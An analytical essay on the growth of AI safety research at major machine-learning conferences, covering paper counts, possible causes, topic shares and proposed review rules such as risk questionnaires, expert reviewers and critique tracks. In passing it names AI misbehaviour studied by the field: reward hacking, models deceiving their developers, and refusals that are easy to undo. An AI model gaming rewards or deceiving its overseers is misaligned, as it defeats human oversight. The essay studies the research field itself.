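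Their safety total is close to the 2,182 in the ten-conference count, but the papers are largely different. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of the papers that the earlier study's model had labelled as safety. Their own first pass classed only 27% of these as safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics. The two studies' labels matched for 81% of ethics papers. The totals are close partly because Roytburg and Miller did not include the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, where safety was by then common.

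Growth looks much more gradual under an even wider definition. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts any work on making AI systems perform as intended with minimal adverse side effects in real use, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. By ETO's count, researchers in the United States published 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, and the annual number grew by 66%. China's annual number grew by 365%. Over the same years, the number of safety papers in the three-conference count grew 41-fold.

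Some of the growth in the narrow counts comes from how the researchers defined safety research. Silva and Oduro class an attack on an image classifier as reliability research and an attack on a language model as safety research. A researcher who has long studied how to fool models could therefore start to count as a safety researcher by switching from images to text.

Excluding attacks, defences, safeguards, alignment training and tests for harmful behaviour gives a rough limit on this effect. Together, these topics made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025. Excluding all of them would be too strict, since much of this work is new, but even then safety's share would have risen sixfold, from 0.4% to about 2.5%.

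### Whether the 2020 rule caused the rise

Safety's share hardly rose in 2021 and 2022. If writing impact statements had drawn many people to safety, the share should have started to climb in about 2021, when authors could first have chosen a project with the rule in mind. In the three-conference count, it rose by 7.6 percentage points between 2020 and 2026, and 7.3 of those points came after 2022. In the ten-conference count, it averaged 0.7% over 2021 and 2022, up from 0.5% in 2020.

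Safety's share doubled between 2019 and 2020, but this was a difference of only 17 papers. Some of the 2020 papers were also written before the rule existed, because ICLR authors had submitted theirs in autumn 2019.

A slower effect is harder to rule out. A doctoral student who wrote an impact statement in 2020, began to worry about where the field was going and switched to safety might not have published on it until 2023 or 2024. Publication dates alone are not enough to tell that student from one who became interested in safety after using a chatbot.

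Safety research makes up a similar share of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, although ICML began requiring impact statements only in 2024 and ICLR never has. This is some evidence that the requirement had little effect on the share. But many people publish at more than one of these conferences, so if the requirement at NeurIPS changed their interests, the change could also show up at ICLR.

The 2020 statements were also much more about bias and privacy than about loss of control, so any reflection they prompted should have helped ethics research at least as much as safety research, but ethics research did not grow rapidly.

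Silva and Oduro's figures start in 2020, the year of the rule, so they cannot show whether ethics was already growing. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), starts in 2019. It counts papers at six conferences that contained keywords related to responsible AI, a broad category that includes fairness, privacy, transparency and security. The table also shows submissions to AIES, one of the six, which specialises in AI, ethics and society. Those figures come from AIES (2025).

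| Year | Responsible AI papers | Approximate share of accepted papers | Submissions to AIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 329 | 8% | 220 |
| 2020 | 489 | 9.0% | 211 |
| 2021 | 644 | 10.3% | 278 |
| 2022 | 696 | 10.5% | 235 |
| 2023 | 992 | 11.6% | 237 |
| 2024 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 468 |
| 2025 | – | – | 748 |

The shares from 2020 on are the keyword counts divided by the totals that Silva and Oduro give for the same six conferences. The 2019 share is a rougher estimate, based on the assumption that all six grew by 36% in 2020, as ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined did.

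In 2021, the share of responsible AI papers rose slightly, by 1.3 percentage points, and AIES received 67 more submissions than the year before. These increases are the most encouraging sign for the impact statement in these figures, but they are weak evidence that it had an effect. The share rose by nearly as much between 2022 and 2023, and AIES submissions fell in 2022. Interest in AIES grew strongly only in 2024 and 2025, at about the same time as safety research.

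Keyword counts can also mislead. ICML's share of responsible AI papers rose from 3.4% in 2023 to 8.2% in 2024, the year it began requiring impact statements. The rule may not have caused the rise, since the share at NeurIPS fell by as much in the same year, from 13.8% to 9.0%, with no comparable rule change. If the search covered whole papers, the new statements could also have supplied the keywords, and researchers may have changed what they reported without changing their topics.

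The three-conference count would allow a better test, because its ethics class goes back to 2019 and its data are public. Anyone could check whether ethics papers became more common at NeurIPS than at ICLR after 2020.

### Language models, money and public concern

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the ICLR 2023 submission deadline and about two months before the ICML 2023 deadline. The 2024 conferences were the first where most authors could have used ChatGPT before starting their projects. Safety's share nearly tripled that year, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

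What the researchers studied points the same way. In 2020, according to Silva and Oduro, 56% of safety papers were about understanding models. By 2025 that had fallen to 33%, and most of the others were about attacking language models or constraining them. Work on the theory of how an ideal agent would reason fell from 18% of safety papers to under 1%. (With only 34 papers in 2020, that 18% was six papers.)

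Language models also made safety research easier. A student with an ordinary budget can ask a chatbot ten thousand dangerous questions and count how often it answers. Before 2022, such an experiment would have been informative on only a few systems.

Public concern rose too. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, received fewer than 100 reports a year until 2022. It received 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People submit these reports largely from English-language news, so the figures partly measure how much attention journalists pay to AI. They are still relevant here because that attention could have influenced researchers' choices.

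The evidence on funding is thinner. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers in the three-conference count, or about 5% of them. The next two philanthropic funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute, appear in ten and eight. Charitable money probably has more influence than these counts show, because later papers may not mention a grant that paid for a student's first year or for a workshop. Even so, most of these papers do not look like the direct product of safety grants.

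Jobs may matter more, though nobody has measured how much. Google DeepMind staff are authors on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. A doctoral student who hopes to work at one of these companies has a reason to publish on a subject they hire for. In the earlier model of topic choice, the prospect of a job raises the career value of a safety paper without any change in how conferences review it.

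These causes are connected. Language models made the risks seem closer, which drew in money and created jobs, and each of those drew in more researchers. We can't tell from one rising curve how much each cause contributed. But we would expect a sharp rise after 2022 from all of them, and not from the 2020 rule alone.

### Who writes the papers

Safety research used to come mostly from a small community with its own institutes and funders. If that community had started sending its work to conferences instead of posting it online, safety's share of conference papers could have risen without any researcher changing topics.

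There was certainly safety research that could move into conferences. Ethics researchers have had AIES and FAccT since 2018, but *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no comparable peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so it had to draw most of its 1,780 papers from 35 laboratories and other groups and from individual researchers.

Work that moved to these conferences from elsewhere seems to explain only a small part of the growth in the three-conference count. The team searched the safety papers' affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. About 85% of the growth between those two years came from papers in which the search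 found no such link.

The team estimates that it missed around 10% of the links, and including them would raise the 2026 figure to only about 17%. A bigger uncertainty is what the other authors worked on before. Some had probably never worked on anything like safety, while others may have studied robustness or explanation for years, and that work now counts as safety research. Separating the two groups would require tracing the authors' earlier papers, and the public list of papers would be a good place to start.

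### What the papers study

The growth has been very uneven. The table compares the main areas in the two counts, and four smaller ones closely related to the risks safety researchers warn about most often.

| Area | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
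| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 (2.4%) | 11 (0.5%) |
| Scheming and deception | 34 (1.5%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |
| Biological risk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (under 0.1%) |

Alignment training covers methods such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Control research covers ways to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

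Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. Dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, control and biological risk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. The three-conference count is higher for these four areas, at 101 papers or 4.3%, partly because it includes 2026. By either count, very little peer-reviewed work examines whether an AI agent would deceive its developers or help someone make a pathogen, even though safety's share has risen 25-fold.

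Researchers do study these questions, but much of their work appears in company reports, preprints, workshops and blog posts, where authors can publish in days. Silva and Oduro also left out datasets and benchmarks tracks, where one would expect many tests of dangerous capabilities. Some of the work is awkward to publish in full, since a detailed test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon is itself a hazard.

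Commercial usefulness probably also affects which areas grow. Companies need models that follow instructions and refuse embarrassing requests, so alignment training and red-teaming make a product both better and safer. Fewer companies need control research today. It may also be hard for academics to do, because the most interesting systems to study are agents that run inside companies.

Silva and Oduro argue that safety research ignores harm to Black people. They report that none of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentions a Black community. Only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study human participants.

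Part of that contrast follows from the definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this, so they also examined the wording of all 254 papers about race, regardless of class. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Yet several of the 254 papers found that methods meant to make language models less toxic worked badly for speakers of African American English. Those are failures of safety measures, and it would be odd for safety researchers to leave them entirely to another field, even if they think it reasonable for one field to study discrimination and another to study catastrophe.

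Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. In the co-author network that Roytburg and Miller mapped, 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. Only 17% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% with randomly shuffled labels. But in the ten-conference count, both groups published mostly at general machine learning and language conferences, where about two-thirds of ethics papers and 97% of safety papers appeared.

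### Prizes, citations and acceptance

Safety research can become more common without becoming more respected, and the evidence on how safety papers are received is poor.

Safety research had some presence at conferences before the new rules. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a workshop meant to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. It covered fairness, verification and reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Tamirisa and Bharathi, who organised evening meet-ups on safety at the three main conferences, report in *ML Safety Social* that each drew 150 to 300 people in 2023 and 2024. Those are good turnouts, but people who already care about a subject will come to meet each other whatever everyone else thinks of it.

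Prizes are a better sign of standing, because award committees choose from the whole programme. In 2024 ICML gave one of its best-paper awards to *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a study of whether a weaker judge can find the truth by listening to stronger models argue. In 2025 ICLR gave an outstanding paper award to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which explains why a model's refusals are easy to undo. A NeurIPS best paper that year, *Artificial Hivemind*, counts as safety research only under some definitions. It found that training on human preferences makes language models' answers more alike.

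These awards show that safety papers can receive a conference's top honours, but not that they do so more often than other papers. If the three conferences gave out 20 awards in a year when safety made up 6% of papers, we would expect about one to go to a safety paper by chance, so two or three would be weak evidence of a higher rate. Oral presentations would provide a larger sample, though conferences still select only a small fraction of accepted papers for them. The three-conference data link each safety paper to its public record, but no one seems to have published a count of how many were selected for talks.

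The available citation figures compare safety articles only with one another, so they do not show the subject's standing within AI research. According to ETO, safety articles with an author in the United States had received an average of 48 citations each, compared with 36 for China and 38 for the United Kingdom. Those with an author at Carnegie Mellon University averaged 90, and those from Microsoft almost 100. To judge the subject's standing, we would need the average for other AI papers of the same age. Even then, a few famous papers can raise any average, and under the broad definition of safety, a heavily cited paper on fairness would raise the average for safety.

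Nobody appears to have published the acceptance rate for safety submissions, which would be the most useful number, and both counts cover only accepted papers. But overall acceptance rates stayed between 20% and 30%, which limits how much a change in reviewers' attitudes could have contributed. If reviewers once accepted just 10% of safety papers and now accept 30%, that change would have tripled safety's share of accepted papers. The share grew 25-fold, so even in this extreme case, safety's share of submissions must have grown more than eightfold.

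A researcher could run the same classification on all of ICLR's 2026 submissions, including the rejected ones, and compare acceptance rates. A lower rate for safety papers would not prove prejudice, because a field with so many newcomers may produce more weak papers. Comparing scores for significance and technical soundness would help separate the two explanations. If reviewers found safety papers as sound as others but less important, that would suggest low standing, which a conference could try to change.

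## Which review rules could raise the standing of safety research

Nobody has measured whether a review rule can raise the standing of safety research, so we can only judge the main proposals by how similar rules have worked. The most promising ones would change which papers reviewers accept, either by assigning safety papers to expert reviewers or by giving more credit for evaluations, replications and negative results. Requiring every author to discuss catastrophic risk would be simpler, but it would mostly change what authors write.

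The table gives rough forecasts for each proposal.

| Proposal | Reporting | Conduct | Topic choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required account of catastrophic risk | Large effect | Small | Very small | Time for authors and reviewers |
| Safety area or track with expert reviewers | Small | Small, unless the track has its own rules | Moderate, over several years | Finding the experts |
| Awards and talks for safety papers | None | Very small | Small | Fewer honours for other work |
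| Ethics review of dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Moderate, if acceptance is conditional | Could discourage safety research | Scarce specialists and delays |
| Credit for evaluations, replications and negative results | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak papers and disputes between authors |

### A required account of catastrophic risk

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) wrote a questionnaire that a conference could adapt, although they meant it for people writing safety papers and did not propose it as a conference rule. Existential risks, or x-risks, are those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. The "x-risk sheet" has 15 questions. Seven require written answers, and the other eight each have a box to tick if the answer is yes.

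| | Question | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How should the work reduce existential risk? | Authors set out their case and, ideally, the likely objections |
| 2 | Which dangers does it reduce directly? | Examples are deceptive models and AI weapons |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect? | Accidents also have indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture |
| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | Some useful research could not avert a catastrophe |
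| 5 | Tick: do the results depend on strong assumptions, dated models or delicate settings? | Fragile results are less likely to influence how AI develops |
| 6 | Tick: is it implausible that any practical system could far outperform people at the task? | If so, a future human-level AI could make the work obsolete |
| 7 | Tick: does the method depend on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability? | People make mistakes, and more general methods tend to win |
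| 8 | Tick: does it trade off strongly against capabilities or economic value? | Companies may not use it unless regulation forces them to |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Authors have to argue that the balance improves |
| 10 | How might it speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer? | Authors look for drawbacks in their own work |
| 11 | Tick: does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | This suggests side effects on capabilities |
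| 12 | Tick: does it help with general goals such as efficiency, reasoning or planning? | This is a second check for side effects |
| 13 | Tick: in people, does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability? | Improving it may just mean making the system smarter |
| 14 | Tick: does it advance safety along with, or by way of, other capabilities? | Researchers have many ways to improve safety without doing this |
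| 15 | What else should readers know? | Authors can explain their answers and doubts |

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers. One of these introduced a standard form of adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on inputs designed to cause mistakes. They ticked question 8 for this paper because the method makes models less accurate on ordinary inputs and more expensive to train. For one of their own papers, on moral behaviour in text games, they acknowledged under question 10 that they had modified a widely used software library to generate text faster. These answers are specific and candid, but Hendrycks and Mazeika had also designed the questions.

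Most of the 15 questions would make little sense to a researcher who works on image compression. Question 10 is the easiest to apply to every paper, but ICML would first have to stop letting authors omit speculative risks from general-purpose methods. Nearly all authors would then submit an answer, as they did for the 2020 impact statement, and many would have a language model write it.

A narrower question might also change what researchers do. Organisers could ask researchers who submit a new training method whether they tested if it makes a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and what they found. Researchers could still answer "no", but an honest "yes" would require an experiment that reviewers could check.

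The organisers of a 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety tried prizes instead of a requirement. They offered $50,000 for explaining how a paper relates to existential risk, the same amount as for the best papers. Unlike a compulsory form, prizes reward good answers, but people who submit to a safety workshop are probably already interested in the subject.

### Expert reviewers

A conference can list safety as a subject with almost no effort. The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, which publishes mathematical research on computing and society, includes "AI Safety and Alignment" among the nine topics in its call for 2027. Theorists who read the call learn that the committee will consider a paper on alignment, but not whether the reviewers will understand it.

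Assigning knowledgeable reviewers should help more, because they could raise a good safety paper's chance of acceptance. In the earlier model of topic choice, raising that chance from 20% to 28% was enough to make safety the better choice for a new doctoral student. Conferences can provide such reviewers through a separate track, as NeurIPS did for datasets, but a track can also attract work that would have been published elsewhere anyway.

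Organisers could get much of the benefit of a separate safety track without creating one by assigning safety papers to area chairs who know the field and letting those chairs choose the reviewers. The papers would keep their main-track status. However, people in a small field may be too kind to one another's work or share the same blind spots, so each paper should also have at least one reviewer from outside the field.

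Expert review of every safety paper would require many qualified reviewers. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026. If safety papers have an average acceptance rate of about 27%, authors submitted around 3,700, which would need about 11,000 reviews at three per paper. The field is growing rapidly, so many recent authors could serve as reviewers.

### Awards and talks

An award raises the career value of a paper, but few people win one. Suppose ICLR and ICML had each reserved a prize for safety in 2026, and each prize was worth as much as ten ordinary papers, or 1,000 points in the model. Averaged over 999 accepted safety papers, the two prizes would add about 2 points per paper. With a 20% chance of acceptance, the expected value of a new safety project would rise by 0.4 points, far less than the 5 needed to close the gap with capabilities work. Giving talks to an extra 5% of accepted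 safety papers would raise that expected value by 1 point, if each talk were worth as much as a second paper.

Prizes could have more influence than this suggests. Strong researchers have a better than average chance of winning, and a student who doubts that safety is a respectable subject may notice an award for safety work more than a large number of safety posters.

Award committees can also choose badly. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) lists several prominent papers that other researchers later contested. In 2022, for example, ICML named *Privacy for Free* an outstanding paper for its claim that a way of condensing training data also protects privacy. Carlini and colleagues responded that the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline.

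A similar mistake could lead a company to rely on a flawed safeguard. Organisers could wait two or three years before awarding a safety prize, to give other researchers time to try to break the method, but the delay would make the prize less useful to a doctoral student looking for a job.

### Ethics review of dangerous capabilities

NeurIPS reviewers can already flag a paper over safety and security concerns. A conference could go further by naming the capabilities that concern it, sending the relevant papers to specialists, and making acceptance conditional on safeguards. It could borrow its categories from AI companies, whose safety frameworks, according to Silva and Oduro, converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control.

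The conditions matter because rejection alone usually changes little, judging by the flagged ICLR papers that reappeared with the same methods.

Review would often come too late to keep a dangerous method from spreading. Anyone can read ICLR submissions while reviewers are discussing them, and many authors post their papers online before submitting. Rejecting such a paper would deny its authors a credential but leave the method available. A confidential check by specialists before publication would be safer, but it would have to be quick, and authors could bypass it by posting the paper themselves.

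The specialists would also have to weigh the protective value of safety research, or the stricter review could end up discouraging it.

### Credit for evaluations, replications and negative results

Safety research depends heavily on finding out whether safeguards and tests work, which reviewers may undervalue if they expect a new method.

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a track for refutations and critiques, in which researchers whose paper is criticised could take part in the review. They argue that conferences have no official way to correct published work and that reviewers have only a few weeks to find errors. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival. The researcher described the error on Twitter but never published it, saying that the field would not value such a paper.

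Such a track could give researchers a reason to run fairer tests, because they would expect others to check their results. It could also change which topics they choose by making it possible to build a career on finding faults. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their case rely on anecdotes. Demand is also uncertain, since the replication track at NeurIPS accepted only 16 papers in 2026. Researchers might also use a critique to attack a rival or to publish a trivial correction.

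NeurIPS lets main-track authors label a paper "negative results". But its examples of such papers are a proof that several standards of fairness cannot all hold at once and a famous experiment that upset accepted ideas about how neural networks learn. A careful study showing that one alignment method doesn't work on newer models would probably seem less significant than these. Organisers who want more of these studies should require less significance but the same rigour.

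This proposal has a political advantage over the others because organisers can adopt it without defining safety. A critique of an image classifier would qualify as easily as a critique of a safeguard.

### Capabilities work under a safety label

Any reward for safety research gives authors a reason to relabel other work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the title word for presenting improvements in capabilities as advances in safety. They tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything different from general ability, in three steps:

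1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and put each benchmark on the same scale. This gives a matrix *B* with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its row of *B* multiplied by these weights, (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the models.
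3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and 0% means that they are unrelated.

For two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 78.7% on MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By this measure, the two alignment benchmarks look like tests of capability, which makes sense because people prefer smarter assistants.

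With only 26 models, the true figure for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a particular paper is safetywashing. Even if stronger models generally score better on a benchmark, a new method may improve the score without making the model more capable.

To judge a single paper, reviewers would do better to use Hendrycks and Mazeika's earlier suggestion that authors measure how their method affects both safety and capabilities. If a method raises a model's resistance to attack by ten points and leaves its general test scores unchanged, the safety claim is fairly convincing. If both rise, the method may only be a better way to train models. A conference could require both measurements for any paper submitted as safety research, and reviewers could check them. It should not set a fixed limit on capability gains, because some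 methods that make models safer also make them more useful.

Ren and colleagues recommended that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capabilities. NeurIPS published the paper in its datasets track, but none of the three main conferences appears to have made the recommendation a rule. The paper's criticism applies most directly to alignment training, which made up about a fifth of the safety papers at those conferences between 2019 and 2026. Much of that work may be valuable for safety, but classifying it as safety research doesn't show that it is.

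### Who decides what counts as safety

A conference that rewards safety research has to define safety, and critics dispute the usual definition. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers, of which eight mention race and none focuses on it. They argue that how the field is defined determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. In their view, company frameworks influence which tests people build, and those tests influence what researchers can get funded and published. A safety track that used the same categories would reinforce this influence.

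The definition of safety can include discrimination. Silva and Oduro name two companies, NVIDIA and Cohere, whose frameworks cover it. A conference could also require anyone proposing a safeguard to report how well it works for different groups of users. Authors would then notice failures like those that affect speakers of African American English.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue more generally for a broad definition of safety. They reviewed 383 papers and found a wide range of work on the practical problems of current systems. They warn that treating safety as existential risk may exclude people who approach it differently, and may create resistance among those who doubt predictions of such risk. Requiring every author to complete an x-risk sheet could provoke this resistance.

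A broad definition of safety could also leave little room for research on deception or control. The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noise and outliers in data, an established subject that could easily fill a new track. Organisers could avoid some of the argument over what counts as safety by naming particular risks in the call for papers instead of just using the word "safety".

Some researchers will object that any such list lets a few program chairs decide what the whole field should care about. Chairs already make similar decisions when they open tracks, choose subject headings and ban certain kinds of research, but they could be wrong about which risks matter. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) points out that nobody can verify a judgement of novelty or significance at the time of review, and proposes limiting the authority of each judgement before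 it can influence the decision. For safety papers, this could mean that one reviewer's belief that a risk is unrealistic, or urgent, would not be enough to decide the outcome. A vote by the program committee and an expiry date would also make a new rule easier to accept.

### Overloaded reviewers

Even a small addition to the review form can take a lot of reviewers' time at a large conference. According to STOC, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. With three reviews per paper, a question that takes five minutes to assess would add 15,000 hours of reviewing.

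To limit the reviewing load, ICLR capped each author at 20 papers for 2027 and planned to desk reject excess submissions at random until every author was within the limit. The chairs acknowledged in a blog post that people felt strongly both for and against the new policy.

Several position papers propose ways to get more or better reviews:

- Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, would let authors rate their reviews and give reviewers formal credit.
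- *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) proposes points that researchers earn by reviewing and can spend at any of the major conferences.
- *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem* (2025) recommends language models that check facts, guide reviewers and assist area chairs.

These proposals are about review in general, but conferences could use them to support safety rules. For example, they could offer extra points for assessing dangerous capabilities, or use software to find papers with missing safety tests and send only those to a human reviewer. Without such help, reviewers would have to divide their time between a new safety question and checking whether the results are correct.

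### The limits of conference rules

Conference rules apply only to submitted work. In 2020 OpenAI submitted its GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS and wrote a long impact statement for it. Three years later, it published its GPT-4 technical report independently and withheld the model's size, training data and training method. No conference could have required OpenAI to disclose more, because it did not need one to publish the report.

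AI companies also publish much of their safety research on their own websites. At most about 10% of the safety papers counted at the three main conferences had an author from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Strict rules would therefore mainly affect academics. If the rules were burdensome enough, company researchers might submit less of their safety work, and outside reviewers would see even less of it.

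Conferences have some indirect influence on companies. Companies hire many of their researchers from universities, and people who have learned to test for dangerous side effects may continue to do so there. Credit for critiques could also cover more of companies' work than a required statement, because academics can examine any model or safety claim a company makes public, even if it submitted no paper.

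### How quickly a conference can change

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced several unusual rules for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. After intense debate, the 99-member program committee voted for the changes:

- Each author can submit at most five papers.
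- Authors give their names, and the organisers make all submissions public.
- An author explains each paper in a video, which only reviewers can see.
- Authors and reviewers can use language models but must disclose it.

The video that STOC requires from authors is much harder to fake than a checklist answer, because an author has to appear in it and speak for 20 to 30 minutes. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

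STOC's public list had 1,665 papers just after the November deadline, compared with about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee had predicted 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The limit of five papers per author may have prevented a larger increase, and at least one researcher reached it, but nobody knows how many papers people would have submitted without it. Some of the 1,665 may have dropped out two weeks later, when the videos were due.

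STOC shows that a conference can make large changes to its requirements within one annual cycle, but it is too early to tell whether the changes work. The organisers call them experiments, and authors will not learn the decisions until February 2027. A safety rule might also be harder to pass. STOC's committee was responding to a surge in papers that everyone expected, while machine learning researchers still disagree about how seriously to take catastrophic risk.
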